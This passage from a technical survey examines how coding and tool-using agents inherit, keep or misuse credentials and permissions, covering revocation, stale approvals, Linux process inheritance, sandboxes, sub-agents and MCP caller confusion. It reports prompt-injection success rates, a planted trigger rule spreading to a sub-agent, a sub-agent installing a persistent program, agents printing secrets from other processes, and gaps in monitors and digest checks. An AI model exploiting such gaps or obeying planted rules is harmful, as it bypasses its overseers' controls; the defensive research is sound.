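The 40-second limit depends on accurate clocks and on the parent's signing key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator then has to fall back on ordinary revocation over the network. When both conditions hold, Zhu and Wang suggest heartbeats as an efficient way to cut off a whole line of descendants.

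A heartbeat also proves only that something with the parent's key is still running. If the maintainer's agent rewrote itself at 09:50 and kept signing, its sub-agents would keep their access. Deochake says his system relies on outside monitoring to detect misbehavior. The total delay is the time to detect a change plus the time to act on it. With hourly measurements and 10-second heartbeats, this delay can reach 60 minutes and 40 seconds, so faster revocation helps little until detection is faster too.

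### Stale information about the outside world

An agent that is exactly what the maintainer approved can still act on outdated information. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this using simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They excluded prompt-injection tests and tasks with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, they found a possible time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, where one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

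They tried three countermeasures. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of flawed plans from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were so specific that the agent had few other ways to carry them out. The second is a monitor that stops risky pairs of tool calls. GPT-4o identifies the risky pairs in advance, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the flawed sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced.

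The third countermeasure merges a risky pair into one tool, so the second step runs without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Merging suits tasks that follow a rule someone can write in advance, such as "book the room if it is free". It works less well when the model has to think about the first result, because that thinking causes the delay.

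With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% is puzzling because Lilienthal and Hong had found the flaw by hand in 55 of the 66 plans. The figure would make sense if it counted only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. Either way, the drop is about three tasks with one model, so the shorter gap is the stronger result.

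Web pages are a harder setting because they change on their own. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 while the agent is deciding and $700 by the time the agent clicks. Other pages move a button or let a one-time password expire. Every agent failed on at least one of these three kinds of change.

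Agents that click on screen coordinates hit whatever has moved there in the meantime. Agents that refer to a specific page element often coped with a new layout, because a click on an element that has disappeared usually just fails. But referring to an element didn't help with the ticket, where the button stayed in place and only the price changed.

Jiang and colleagues add a monitor that records changes to the page while the model plans. If it has recorded any when the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the interval between the check and the action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The monitor can't eliminate the interval, because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page. Only a service that checks and acts in one step could eliminate it. Because any recorded change cancels the action, a page that keeps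 refreshing could also block harmless actions.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

Sometimes the agent and the facts are unchanged, but the task that justified a permission is over. This is common with coding agents because they store approvals so that users don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight production coding agents store approvals. Four of them (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) turn an approval into a stored rule that can allow later actions without asking.

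The rules differ in how much they cover. OpenCode stores the exact command, Codex the beginning of the command with its arguments, Gemini CLI the base command, and Goose only the name of the tool. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of actions that normally need approval could run without it after a series of ordinary tasks. In Goose, the share was 100% after one task. In Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. In Codex and OpenCode, it was only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

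The team then tested whether old approvals make prompt injection more dangerous, using 508 AgentDojo cases and six models. They broke a successful attack into three steps: the model attempts the harmful action, a stored approval lets it through, and the action has the intended effect. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 tasks, the calculation is:

0.476 × 0.995 × 0.741 ≈ 0.351

With stored approvals, 35.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with none when there were no stored approvals, even though the model then attempted the harmful action in 90% of cases. Stored approvals coincided with fewer attempts, but almost none of those attempts still needed approval. The success rate was 27.9% for GPT-4.1. It stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, because that model attempted the harmful action only once in each run of the test.

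The initial zero is partly a matter of definition, because an attack that has to stop for approval counts as a failure, even though a tired user might approve it in real use. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately search for harmless earlier tasks whose approvals will cover the later attack. The results therefore show what stored approvals make possible, but they don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

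Narrower approvals greatly reduced the problem. After 64 tasks, the highest success rate for any model was 35.1% with approvals for a whole tool, 11.6% with approvals for a group of resources, and 3.9% with approvals for one exact resource. Only approvals that ended with the task brought the rate to zero for every model, but they require users to approve the same action again in the next task.

A test on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose shows why even an exact match isn't enough. In its 55 cases, the approved action stayed the same while something it depended on changed, such as the program that a command's name refers to. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. Where only a file's contents had changed, the increases were 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, though there were just two such cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing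 the facts the user's consent depended on and asking again when those facts change, but they leave open which facts would be sufficient.

A permission can also outlast its purpose within a single task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file through a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that type of access. When the tests pass or the subtask ends, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of options. It does this only in response to trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, so the handle stays valid if the model merely writes that the subtask is complete.

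For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated write permissions, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes and the other version allowed them. Withdrawing permissions did not change which tasks were completed in these cases. Since the second version could not withdraw anything, it was certain to fail these tests. The experiment confirms that PORTICO's mechanism works, but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions on their own.

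PORTICO needs a written contract that states which extra permissions a task may require and what ends them. If the contract allows too much, PORTICO will too. All the agent's tools must go through the system, and its catalogue must correctly describe what each call can affect. PORTICO's test setup handled requests one at a time, so no permission could end while a call was under way. A system that handles several requests at once must check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect. Otherwise, an approved call could go through after its permission has ended.

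## When the agent's process runs another program

At 09:10 in the example, the agent's process starts running a second program, which the maintainer never approved. How much of the agent's access this program receives depends on Linux's general rules for what carries over from one program to the next, and on any further controls the maintainer has added.

### What the second program receives

A harness can replace itself with another program, or fork a child process and let the child run that program. Harnesses usually fork for shell commands, because they need to keep running and collect the output.

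When a process executes another program, the new program replaces its memory, but the process keeps nearly everything else. The execve page of Linux man-pages lists the exceptions, most of which are technical, such as timers and memory locks. According to the fork page of Linux man-pages, a forked child receives a copy of even the parent's entire memory, along with copies of its open file descriptors, the numbers through which a program refers to open files and network connections.

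| | After re-execution | In a forked child |
|---|---|---|
| Process ID | Same | New |
| Memory | New contents | Copy |
| Environment variables | Whichever ones the old program passes on | Copy |
| Open files and connections | Still open, unless marked to close | Copy |
| User identity | Usually the same | Same |
| Control group | Same | Same |
| seccomp and Landlock restrictions | Same | Same |

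A control group is a set of processes that the kernel holds to the same rules, such as a memory limit. Seccomp blocks selected requests to the kernel, and Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use. The user identity changes only if the new program's file has a "set-user-ID" mark, which makes the program run with the file owner's rights. An administrator can make the kernel ignore this mark.

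Whether the second program gets the agent's credential depends on where the agent keeps it. Starting the second program erases a token held only in memory. A token in an environment variable survives if the old program passes on its environment, as programs usually do. If the token is in a file, the second program can normally read it because it runs under the same user account. If the agent has already logged in to the repository server, the second program may not need the token, because the open connection also survives.

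### Inherited restrictions and inherited grants

When an agent runs another program, Linux passes on both the agent's restrictions and its permissions. A Landlock rule that confines the agent to its project directory should also apply to every program the agent runs, because otherwise the agent could escape by starting a shell. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents' commands that relies on this inheritance. The sandbox forks a child process, installs the Landlock and seccomp rules there, and only then lets the child replace itself with the untrusted command.

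When a second program inherits the agent's restrictions, the sandbox stays intact because those restrictions protect the machine whichever program is running. Inheriting the agent's grants can give authority to a program nobody approved, because the maintainer based those grants on what the agent was, which is no evidence about the second program.

A coding agent has to run compilers, tests and Git, the program that manages the repository. Dropping every grant on re-execution would be simple, but if Git doesn't receive permission to push, the agent may be unable to push at all. The system therefore needs a way to determine which grants should pass to which programs.

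### Network permissions that follow a control group

Sagayam (2026), in *ProcRoute*, presents a system in which grants pass to new programs by default and an optional check can stop them. ProcRoute is a network-authorization system for company computers and not an agent product. Many companies let remote staff reach internal servers through a VPN while their other traffic goes straight to the internet. Once the VPN is connected, every program on the laptop can use it, including malware from a phishing email. ProcRoute limits internal access to approved applications:

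1. An administrator lists the internal network addresses and the ones that each approved application may use.
2. A controller, running with administrator rights, creates a control group for each application and starts the application inside it.
3. When a process tries to open a connection, a small program in the kernel checks whether the address is internal. External connections always go through.
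4. For an internal address, it looks up the process's control group and the application that the group belongs to. It allows the connection only if that application has a matching grant.

Sagayam writes the lookup as

prin(pid) = bind(cg(pid)),

where cg gives the control group of the process with ID pid, and bind gives the application for that group. The program file doesn't appear in this formula. A re-executed process stays in its control group and a child joins its parent's, so both keep their grants whatever program they run. If the maintainer's repository server were on such an internal network, the second program could connect to it at 09:10 just as the agent could.

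The optional check also verifies the program file. The administrator stores a SHA-256 digest for an application, and ProcRoute cancels a process's earlier verification each time the process re-executes. The controller then hashes the running program's file and restores the verification if the result matches the stored digest. Until then, the kernel refuses all new internal connections from the process. In the example, the second program would run but could not open a new connection to the repository server.

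The cancellation comes first, so the new program can't use the old approval while the controller is still hashing. This also means that even the correct program is refused if it tries to connect too soon after starting, and has to try again.

The check doesn't suit coding agents very well, because ProcRoute stores only one digest per application. If the harness pushes by running Git, Git's digest won't match the harness's, and the check blocks a legitimate push. The maintainer could give Git its own control group and grant, but then the controller would have to start Git, because an agent without administrator rights can't move a process into another group.

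The paper is also unclear about whether forked child processes that don't re-execute keep their grants. Sagayam writes that they do, unconditionally. But the check looks for a verification under the process's own ID, each new child has a new ID, and the paper describes no step that copies the verification. By that description, the check should refuse them.

In Sagayam's tests, ProcRoute blocked all 82 connection attempts by an unapproved process and let none through in 1.24 million attempts while the controller was reloading the policy. But the unapproved process never belonged to an approved control group, so these tests don't show what happens when an approved process re-executes.

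ProcRoute can also leave the decision to a gateway at the other end of the VPN. The laptop then only labels its traffic with the application's number. Sagayam defines the label by the control group alone, so the digest check would help only if the laptop also enforced the rules.

### What a digest of the program file misses

ProcRoute's check has the same weakness with scripts as SPIRE's digest of the program binary. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel runs a script by loading the interpreter named in its first line and passing it the script's file name. If an agent written in Python re-executes as a different Python script, it loses its verification but regains it a moment later because the interpreter is the same. Sagayam doesn't discuss scripts.

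Most programs also load shared libraries, which are separate files of code, and a digest of the main file doesn't cover them. Sagayam excludes library injection and all other attacks inside an approved process from the threat model. All the code in a process belongs to the same control group, so ProcRoute can't distinguish injected code from the original code.

ProcRoute partly addresses connections that are already open. It checks a TCP connection only when a process opens it. If an administrator later withdraws a grant, the controller checks every second for connections made under the old policy and closes them. But the paper doesn't say whether a failed digest check triggers this clean-up. A connection that the agent opened at 09:05 could survive the re-execution at 09:10, and the second program could keep using it unless the harness had set it to close on re-execution.

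Linking the clean-up to the digest check seems feasible. The clean-up would have to become more selective first, because a policy change currently also cuts off some traffic from applications whose grants haven't changed.

### Checking code before it can run

A system that checks every piece of code before it runs can cover libraries too. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) does this inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. As in Omega, hardware privilege levels protect a small monitor, which makes the decisions. Linux runs at a lower privilege level.

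A processor runs code only from memory that the operating system has marked as executable. PS-UIE intercepts three events that lead to this marking: a process starting a program, loading a file as executable code, or making existing memory executable. Each time, Linux sends a request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the executable parts of the file and looks up the digest in a signed policy, and Linux marks the memory only if the monitor allows it. The check catches an altered library even if the program loads it hours after starting.

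PS-UIE also blocks memory from being made executable unless it is backed by a file. That stops injected code, but it can also stop programs that generate machine code while they run, as many JavaScript engines do. PS-UIE does not cover scripts, because the "program interpreter" that Mao and Chang measure is the loader that prepares a binary to run, not a language interpreter such as Python, and a Python script is only data to the processor.

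The main limitation for agents is in the policy itself. Each rule has four fields:

⟨event, role, digest, decision⟩

The role indicates whether the file is a main program, a loader or a library. No field identifies the process or its grant, so the policy controls which code may run on the machine but not which code may use the agent's credential. If the second program at 09:10 is not on the list, the kernel blocks it and the agent's original program receives an error. If it is Git, which the maintainer would have to allow, it starts and inherits everything described earlier.

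PS-UIE also produces evidence that an outside server could use. The monitor logs every decision and adds the hash of each log entry to a running value:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ hash of entry)

A virtual security chip signs the latest value in the chain together with a fresh challenge from the repository server. If anyone changes, deletes or reorders an entry, recomputing the chain gives a different result. The server could therefore learn that the machine had run another program since the agent's launch, which an ordinary certificate wouldn't reveal.

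### Reading a program's arguments safely

A program's arguments can distinguish uses that its digest can't. An agent may use the same Python interpreter to run the project's tests and to run a script that uploads files, but the script names in the arguments differ.

The arguments sit in the process's own memory, so another thread could change them after the supervisor reads them and approves the program but before the kernel reads them again to start it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Sandlock's supervisor therefore freezes every thread and process that shares this memory before it reads the arguments. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses to start the program.

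Wang and Zheng treat the arguments as a signal, not a barrier, because hostile code can rename a program or contain its own version of it. The signal can show when an agent moves from one kind of work to another. For example, installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterward may not. When the supervisor detects the test runner starting, the harness can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. So permissions can shrink when the program changes, but Sandlock doesn't check whether anyone approved the new program.

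The outcome at 09:10 depends on which process re-executes. Sandlock normally sandboxes the commands that the harness starts, but not the harness itself. If the second program is one of these commands, it can use only the files and network destinations the maintainer has listed. If the harness itself re-executes, the supervisor doesn't detect this. A harness can apply fixed Landlock rules to itself at launch, and those would still apply to the second program, but inspecting arguments requires a separate parent process.

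Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a host that wasn't on the list, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. None of the checks tested argument inspection.

### An agent that cannot start other programs

In *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), the agent runs in a sandbox called a cell, where it can't start another program, create a process, open a network connection or read its own project files. It can only send signed requests to a broker, a trusted program outside the agent that checks each operation and carries it out.

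At 09:10 the kernel would refuse the re-execution, and the agent would have to ask the broker to run the second program. The broker looks up the program's name in a list of files that it fixed at start-up, checks the arguments and starts the program in another sandbox. The program gets a cleared environment and can work on most of the project's files, but it has no access to the network, the broker or the agent's signing key. Linux normally passes nearly everything on to a new program, but the broker passes on only what the policy lists.

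Commey argues that checking a general interpreter's arguments can't make it safe, because the interpreter accepts any program as input. The broker therefore runs Python only in a sandbox where a harmful script can reach little, and doesn't try to identify scripts.

An approved program can also start an unapproved one. In several incidents disclosed in 2025 and 2026, coding agents had permission to run apparently harmless Git commands, and Git then ran a command named in the repository's configuration. The permission check had approved Git by name, but not the program that Git started.

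Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks, 21 of which worked by running programs. With a list of allowed commands, 18 of these succeeded, and adding an ordinary command sandbox reduced that to 12. With cells and the broker, none succeeded, though two requests waited for a human reviewer. When Commey kept the broker but removed the sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks in which the agent acted directly succeeded, including one that started a shell.

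Commey also wrote the attacks, and fixed eight flaws in the system while building the suite and reviewing the code. The mechanisms worked against these attacks, but the design could do worse against someone else's attacks.

The design also blocks legitimate work. Only four of seven test workflows succeeded. The three that failed were creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using a form of Git commit that the broker refuses. Git can't use the network, so the maintainer's agent couldn't push with Git at 09:55 and would need a repository that accepts changes through the broker's web requests. The prototype runs only on macOS. It identifies programs by their path, so if somebody with access to the machine replaced a program's file, the broker would run the replacement.

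### What each design costs and whom it trusts

| Design | Measured overhead | Trusted parts |
|---|---|---|
| ProcRoute | 3.6 microseconds per connection; no timing for the digest check | Linux kernel, controller |
| PS-UIE | Starting a program takes 1.11 times as long for a 4 KB file and 9.19 times as long for a 1 MB file | Processor, monitor, signer of the policy, the parts of Linux that forward requests |
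| Sandlock | About 5 milliseconds per wrapped command | Linux kernel, supervisor, harness |
| Cells with a broker | 4.0 milliseconds per request; 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds more per program started | Kernel and its sandbox, broker, author of the policy, human reviewer |

The overheads come from different machines and measure different events, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A few milliseconds per command matter little to an agent that waits seconds for its model, but they matter more in a large build, which may start thousands of programs. PS-UIE checks each program and every library it loads. Its shortcut rejects unknown files without calling the monitor, but it doesn't speed up the approvals that make up normal work. Sandlock sets up its sandbox once for the whole build, although its supervisor still handles some operations inside. Most of the broker's 4 milliseconds goes into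 saving each request to disk so that nobody can replay it after a restart.

Which parts a design trusts matters more when the agent can change. Sandlock assumes the harness can be trusted, so that assumption fails if the harness is what changed at 09:10. Commey assumes that everything inside the cell, including the harness, is hostile from the start. The cell's guarantees therefore hold even if the agent is no longer the one the maintainer approved. However, the broker doesn't detect the change, because it identifies the cell by a key that any code running in the cell can use.

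PS-UIE removes most decisions from Linux but still relies on it to report each event, so a compromised kernel could run new code without sending the monitor a request.

### Programs that the agent does not start itself

An agent can also cause a program to run without starting it. Some code editors automatically run tasks listed in a project's settings. If the agent writes such a task and the developer later opens the project, the editor starts the program as a child process, which inherits the developer's permissions. The agent's sandbox and control group don't apply to it.

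All eight attacks of this kind succeeded against the command sandbox in Commey's tests. The broker blocked three and held five for review, because its policy lists the kinds of file that other tools are known to run. Such a list can't be complete. If the agent changes a test that the developer will run later, only someone who reads the change can tell whether it is harmful.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces such connections with a monitor in the Linux kernel. The monitor marks the agent's process, and every child process inherits the mark. After re-execution the process keeps its mark, but the monitor records that a new version of the program is running. At 09:10 it would record that the process still belongs to the agent's activity and that its program has changed. The mark also passes to files that a marked process writes, and from those files to any process that reads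 them, so it would reach the editor.

Agent-Warden slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It records events but doesn't block them. On a developer's machine, where many tools read the same project files, the mark could soon spread to programs that have little to do with the agent. Agent-Warden is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to deciding which programs may use a grant.

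## When an agent starts sub-agents or shares its identity with other callers

At 09:20 the maintainer's agent starts a sub-agent to review the project's documentation. If the two share a credential, the repository server can't distinguish them. One caller can also be mistaken for another when there is no sub-agent. A tool server may use one agent's login to serve another, or a different program may answer in place of an agent that failed.

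### What a sub-agent can receive from its parent

| What passes on | In the example | Problem if the sub-agent gets all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conversation so far | It includes instructions meant only for the parent |
| Memory | Saved notes and rules | An outdated or planted rule now affects two agents |
| Tools | File search, test runner, repository client | The sub-agent can push, although it only needs to read |
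| Credentials | The 60-minute token | Servers treat the sub-agent as its parent |
| Approvals | "Always allow this command" | The user never considered the sub-agent's task |

Giving a sub-agent too much context can harm its work as well as security. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a sub-agent created casually inherits the conversation it should audit independently. Soldani also writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. If every copy carried the parent's token, their requests would all appear to the server to come from one caller.

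Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may be narrower than its source but never wider. If A(p) is everything the parent may do and A(c) everything the child may do, then

A(c) ⊆ A(p).

The documentation reviewer could receive permission to read the repository for ten minutes, but not to push or spend. Any agent it starts could receive at most the same permissions, and a child's credential must not outlast its parent's.

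Attenuation prevents a child from having more authority than its parent, but it allows the child to have just as much, so someone still has to decide how little the task needs. The rule also applies to each child separately, so it doesn't stop several children from jointly overspending a budget.

A narrower grant works only if something outside the child enforces it. If the parent gives the child its full token and only tells it not to push, the repository server will still accept the child's pushes.

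### Inherited memory, tools and logins

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models a group of agents as a tree in which every agent except the main one has exactly one parent. An agent needs a "spawn" capability to create a child. The child starts with a role (such as retrieval or planning), a set of capabilities, a lifespan and a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all, a selected part or none of its parent's memory.

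The model then sets three limits. A child may read only the memory its mode allows. It may use only the tools and services assigned to its role. An agent may stop only its own direct children, unless it is the main agent. The limit on tools and services is

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)),

where ρ(b) is the role of agent b and τ gives the resources for that role. This differs from attenuation because the parent doesn't appear in the formula. A parent with a modest role could start a child with a powerful one, and the child would be within its limit.

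Cai and colleagues examined three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and ran their attacks on OpenClaw. A new OpenClaw sub-agent can receive its parent's chat history, instruction files and tool settings. OpenClaw also adds the parent's authentication profiles to the sub-agent's own as a fallback. By default, the sub-agent gets every tool except four for managing sessions, so it can run shell commands regardless of its task.

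To test inherited memory, researchers told the main agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. They changed the file and sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn". The sub-agent read out the new contents, although nobody had given it that rule directly. An instruction planted in a main agent could spread to its sub-agents in the same way.

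Another sub-agent, whose starting prompt was unrelated to running commands, ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. In a third test, one sub-agent stopped another after a plain request, although neither had started the other.

A sub-agent also keeps the memory it received at the start. If the maintainer corrects an instruction at 09:25, a sub-agent started at 09:20 may continue to follow the old one. In the experiment on this point, the main agent checked that a shared file contained "SAFE", a sub-agent changed the file, and the main agent then recorded the old result as verified. This evidence is less convincing because two unrelated agents sharing a file could have the same problem without any inherited memory.

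The attacks also worked on five models from other companies, which suggests that the framework is more at fault than any one model. But Cai and colleagues give no success rates, so we don't know how often the attacks work. They also describe sub-agents inheriting their parents' authentication profiles, but don't separately test whether a sub-agent can log in with one.

Hermes and Agent Zero start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so less of the parent's memory reaches the sub-agent. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks' smaller feature sets, since neither framework enforces a limit on what a parent may include.

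Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the agents. When a parent starts a child, the registry records which tools and capabilities the child may use and refuses any that the parent lacks. This refusal adds the attenuation missing from the role formula. The registry then checks every call against the record. Cai and colleagues explain how it would have blocked their attacks, but they don't report testing it.

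The registry's records can't change after the child starts, so no one can get the system to widen the child's permissions or narrow them. If the maintainer withdraws the parent's permission to push at 09:30, a child registered with that permission at 09:20 keeps it. To withdraw the child's permission too, the registry would have to stop the child and register a new one, or check the parent's current authority at each call.

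### What three coding agents pass on

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures inherited permissions directly. It treats coding agents as operating systems because both manage files, processes and network connections for other programs. It compares 116 operating-system mechanisms with their counterparts in agents and tests 25 of them on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ran on the same model, so differences in the results come from the harnesses or from chance.

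In one test, Li and colleagues checked whether a sub-agent could write a file outside the project's workspace. They tested three products in three permission modes (the default, one for editing files and one that bypasses permission checks), with five runs for each combination. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

The result is consistent with attenuation, since no child gained a permission that its parent lacked, but no child lost one either. A sub-agent that only needed to read documentation would still have been able to write wherever its parent could.

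The result covers one kind of action in particular versions of three products. The tests varied only the product and mode, so they don't show what happens when a user defines a sub-agent with fewer tools. Each combination also had only five runs, and five matches out of five are compatible with a true match rate as low as 57% at 95% confidence.

A sub-agent with the same rules as its parent may still be able to do less if it can't ask the user for approval. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses. In Claude Code, fixed rules are applied to an action first, then a classifier model, and the user decides if neither settles it. A foreground sub-agent can ask the user but a background one can't, so Claude Code refuses any action by a background sub-agent that would need the user's approval.

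OpenCode's rules allow an action, deny it or require a user prompt. They are layered, from general defaults to rules for a particular agent type or session, and the last matching rule applies. A harness with rules like these could pass only the parent's deny rules to a sub-agent, which would otherwise follow the rules for its own type.

Suppose the maintainer has approved pushes for the parent and forbidden changes to a release folder. Under deny-only inheritance, the child would inherit the ban on changing the folder but not the approval to push. This is narrower than copying everything, but it doesn't guarantee attenuation. If the parent must ask before it installs a package, there is no deny rule to pass on, so a child whose own rules allow installation could install the package without asking, which its parent can't do. In a system where the last matching rule wins, the inherited denial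 also has to come after the child's own rules, or one of them could override it.

### Processes that outlive a stopped task

A maintainer who notices a problem with a sub-agent or background job will probably try to stop it, but Li and colleagues found that this doesn't always work. Each product behaved the same way in all five of its runs. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right task by interrupting its terminal session. Gemini CLI listed background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its task ID referred to a wrapper shell around the process.

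A process that outlives its task keeps whatever it inherited from the operating system, which may include a token or an open connection. If the maintainer stops a task at 09:30 but its process is still running with the 60-minute token, that process could still push at 09:55. A heartbeat from the parent wouldn't help, because the parent is still running. The maintainer needs to confirm that the process has ended or revoke the credential it holds. Revoking a credential that parent and child share is difficult because it cuts off both.

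### When a tool server serves the wrong caller

Agents can share an identity even if they never exchange a credential. Suppose the maintainer's repository client is an MCP server on a machine that several people use:

1. At 09:05 the maintainer's agent calls the client. The maintainer logs in to the repository and approves access.
2. The client stores the resulting token so that the maintainer doesn't have to log in again.
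3. At 09:15 a colleague's agent calls the same client.
4. The client finds the stored token and uses it without checking who is calling.
5. The repository server receives a valid token and accepts the colleague's push in the maintainer's name.

The colleague's agent never receives the token, and the repository server can't detect the problem because the request comes from the expected client. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion and attributes it partly to the model between the user and the tool server. A conventional application can attach the user's identity to each request, but a tool server can't rely on a model to pass that identity on. Developers therefore often store the authorization from a single login. MCP permits this and doesn't specify which callers may use the stored authorization.

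Huang and colleagues built a program that searches an MCP server's code for the paths from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. It looks for an authorization check on each path. Where a check exists but its effect is unclear, the program calls the tool to see whether the operation succeeds. They ran it on 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and judged 2,846 (46.4%) vulnerable.

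That figure combines several weaknesses. Adding up the study's results for each category of server gives these totals:

| Weakness | Servers | Share of 6,137 |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 | 20.8% |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 | 3.9% |
| Checks during use that are incomplete or rely on shared memory | 1,639 | 26.7% |
| At least one of these | 2,846 | 46.4% |

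Some servers have more than one weakness, so the first three rows add up to more than the last. The repository client in the example belongs in the second row, the smallest group. Some servers in the third row may behave the same way, but others have different gaps. A server in the first row will also serve the wrong caller, because it serves everyone. The 46.4% therefore measures weak authorization in general. The share of servers that reuse one caller's approval for another is lower by an unknown amount.

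The breakdown covers 5,400 servers, listing 2,554 as secure and the rest, 52.7%, as vulnerable. Another 737 servers appear in neither group. In a check on 100 projects, the program's authorization analysis had a false positive rate of 4% to 5% and missed 8% to 10% of the cases it should have found.

A weakness in the code is dangerous only if a second caller can reach the server. Many MCP servers run as local processes connected to one client, and Huang and colleagues tested such servers by calling them through a proxy. They also examined 87 popular MCP projects and found flaws in eight that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Two of these flaws were already known, and the developers of another project had fixed theirs. This smaller study gives a better idea of how often the weakness leads to a serious attack, although popular projects may not be typical.

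### When a substitute answers a retry

An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns parts of a task to other agents. It may identify them only by their position in the workflow. If the documentation reviewer is third, the orchestrator treats whatever responds in that position as the documentation reviewer.

Suppose the reviewer fails at 09:25 and the orchestrator retries the call to the third position. A restarted copy, a different agent or an impostor might answer, and the orchestrator would accept any of them if the reply had the right format.

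*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 147 recorded agent runs from a public benchmark. In 45 of those runs, an agent repeated a tool call after an error, and nothing verified that the second call reached the same endpoint as the first.

Those 45 traces show that the opening occurs in ordinary work, but not that a substitution took place, because nobody was attacking the agents and a missing check doesn't mean that another program answered. They also mostly concern calls to tools rather than one agent replacing another. The broader category of missing identity checks was most common in traces of software repair, at 83.9%, but those runs had only one agent, so there was no second agent for an impostor to replace.

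Bappy and colleagues replaced agents with impostors in a simulated workflow of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers and a reviewer. In 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model, later agents accepted the impostor's false reply and passed it on, which counted as a successful attack. The workflow had no identity check, so the figure measures how often the other agents failed to notice bad content, not how likely an impostor is to get into a real workflow.

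A readable label is a weak substitute for an identity check. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the harness labels a sub-agent's report with its sender before passing it to the parent. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the report's format so that the false label couldn't pass as real. In Codex CLI, the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The study didn't test whether the parent model treated the false label as genuine.

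### Giving each instance its own identity

If the documentation reviewer has its own identity and grant, the repository server can refuse its pushes, log its actions separately and revoke its access without stopping the parent. An MCP server can likewise store each authorization under the caller that obtained it. Huang et al. recommend that the server create a session when a caller connects and tie the token, the caller's identity and the connection to that session. The server then checks the session at every tool call, so the colleague's agent would have to log in for itself.

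Their sample code shows how easily such a check can fail to verify the caller. It reads the token and the stored caller ID from a shared file, then compares that ID with a name supplied when the session starts. If the caller chooses that name, anyone who knows the right one can get a session.

Separate identities also need separate storage. Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. A sub-agent with a narrow token could therefore take its parent's broad one. When they asked the model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked it each time, but the masking came from the model, and the harness would have allowed the agent to print the secret.

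### Proving possession of a key

Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it, because the server doesn't check who is presenting it. Proof of possession ties the token to a private key. The token names the matching public key, and the server sends the caller a fresh random number to sign with the private key. A copied token is useless without that key. An orchestrator can use the same method on a retry and accept the answer only if it comes with a signature from the reviewer's key.

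The check has to happen where one caller could be mistaken for another. If the repository server requires a signature from the MCP client, the client can sign every request, including the colleague's, so the client itself must verify which agent is calling.

A signature shows that the caller can use the key, but not that no one else can. If the parent created the sub-agent's key and kept a copy, it can act as the sub-agent. It could then write a change and approve it too, defeating a rule that requires a different agent for each step. A legitimate replacement with a new key will fail the signature check until someone authorizes it.

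### Binding the proof to one connection and task

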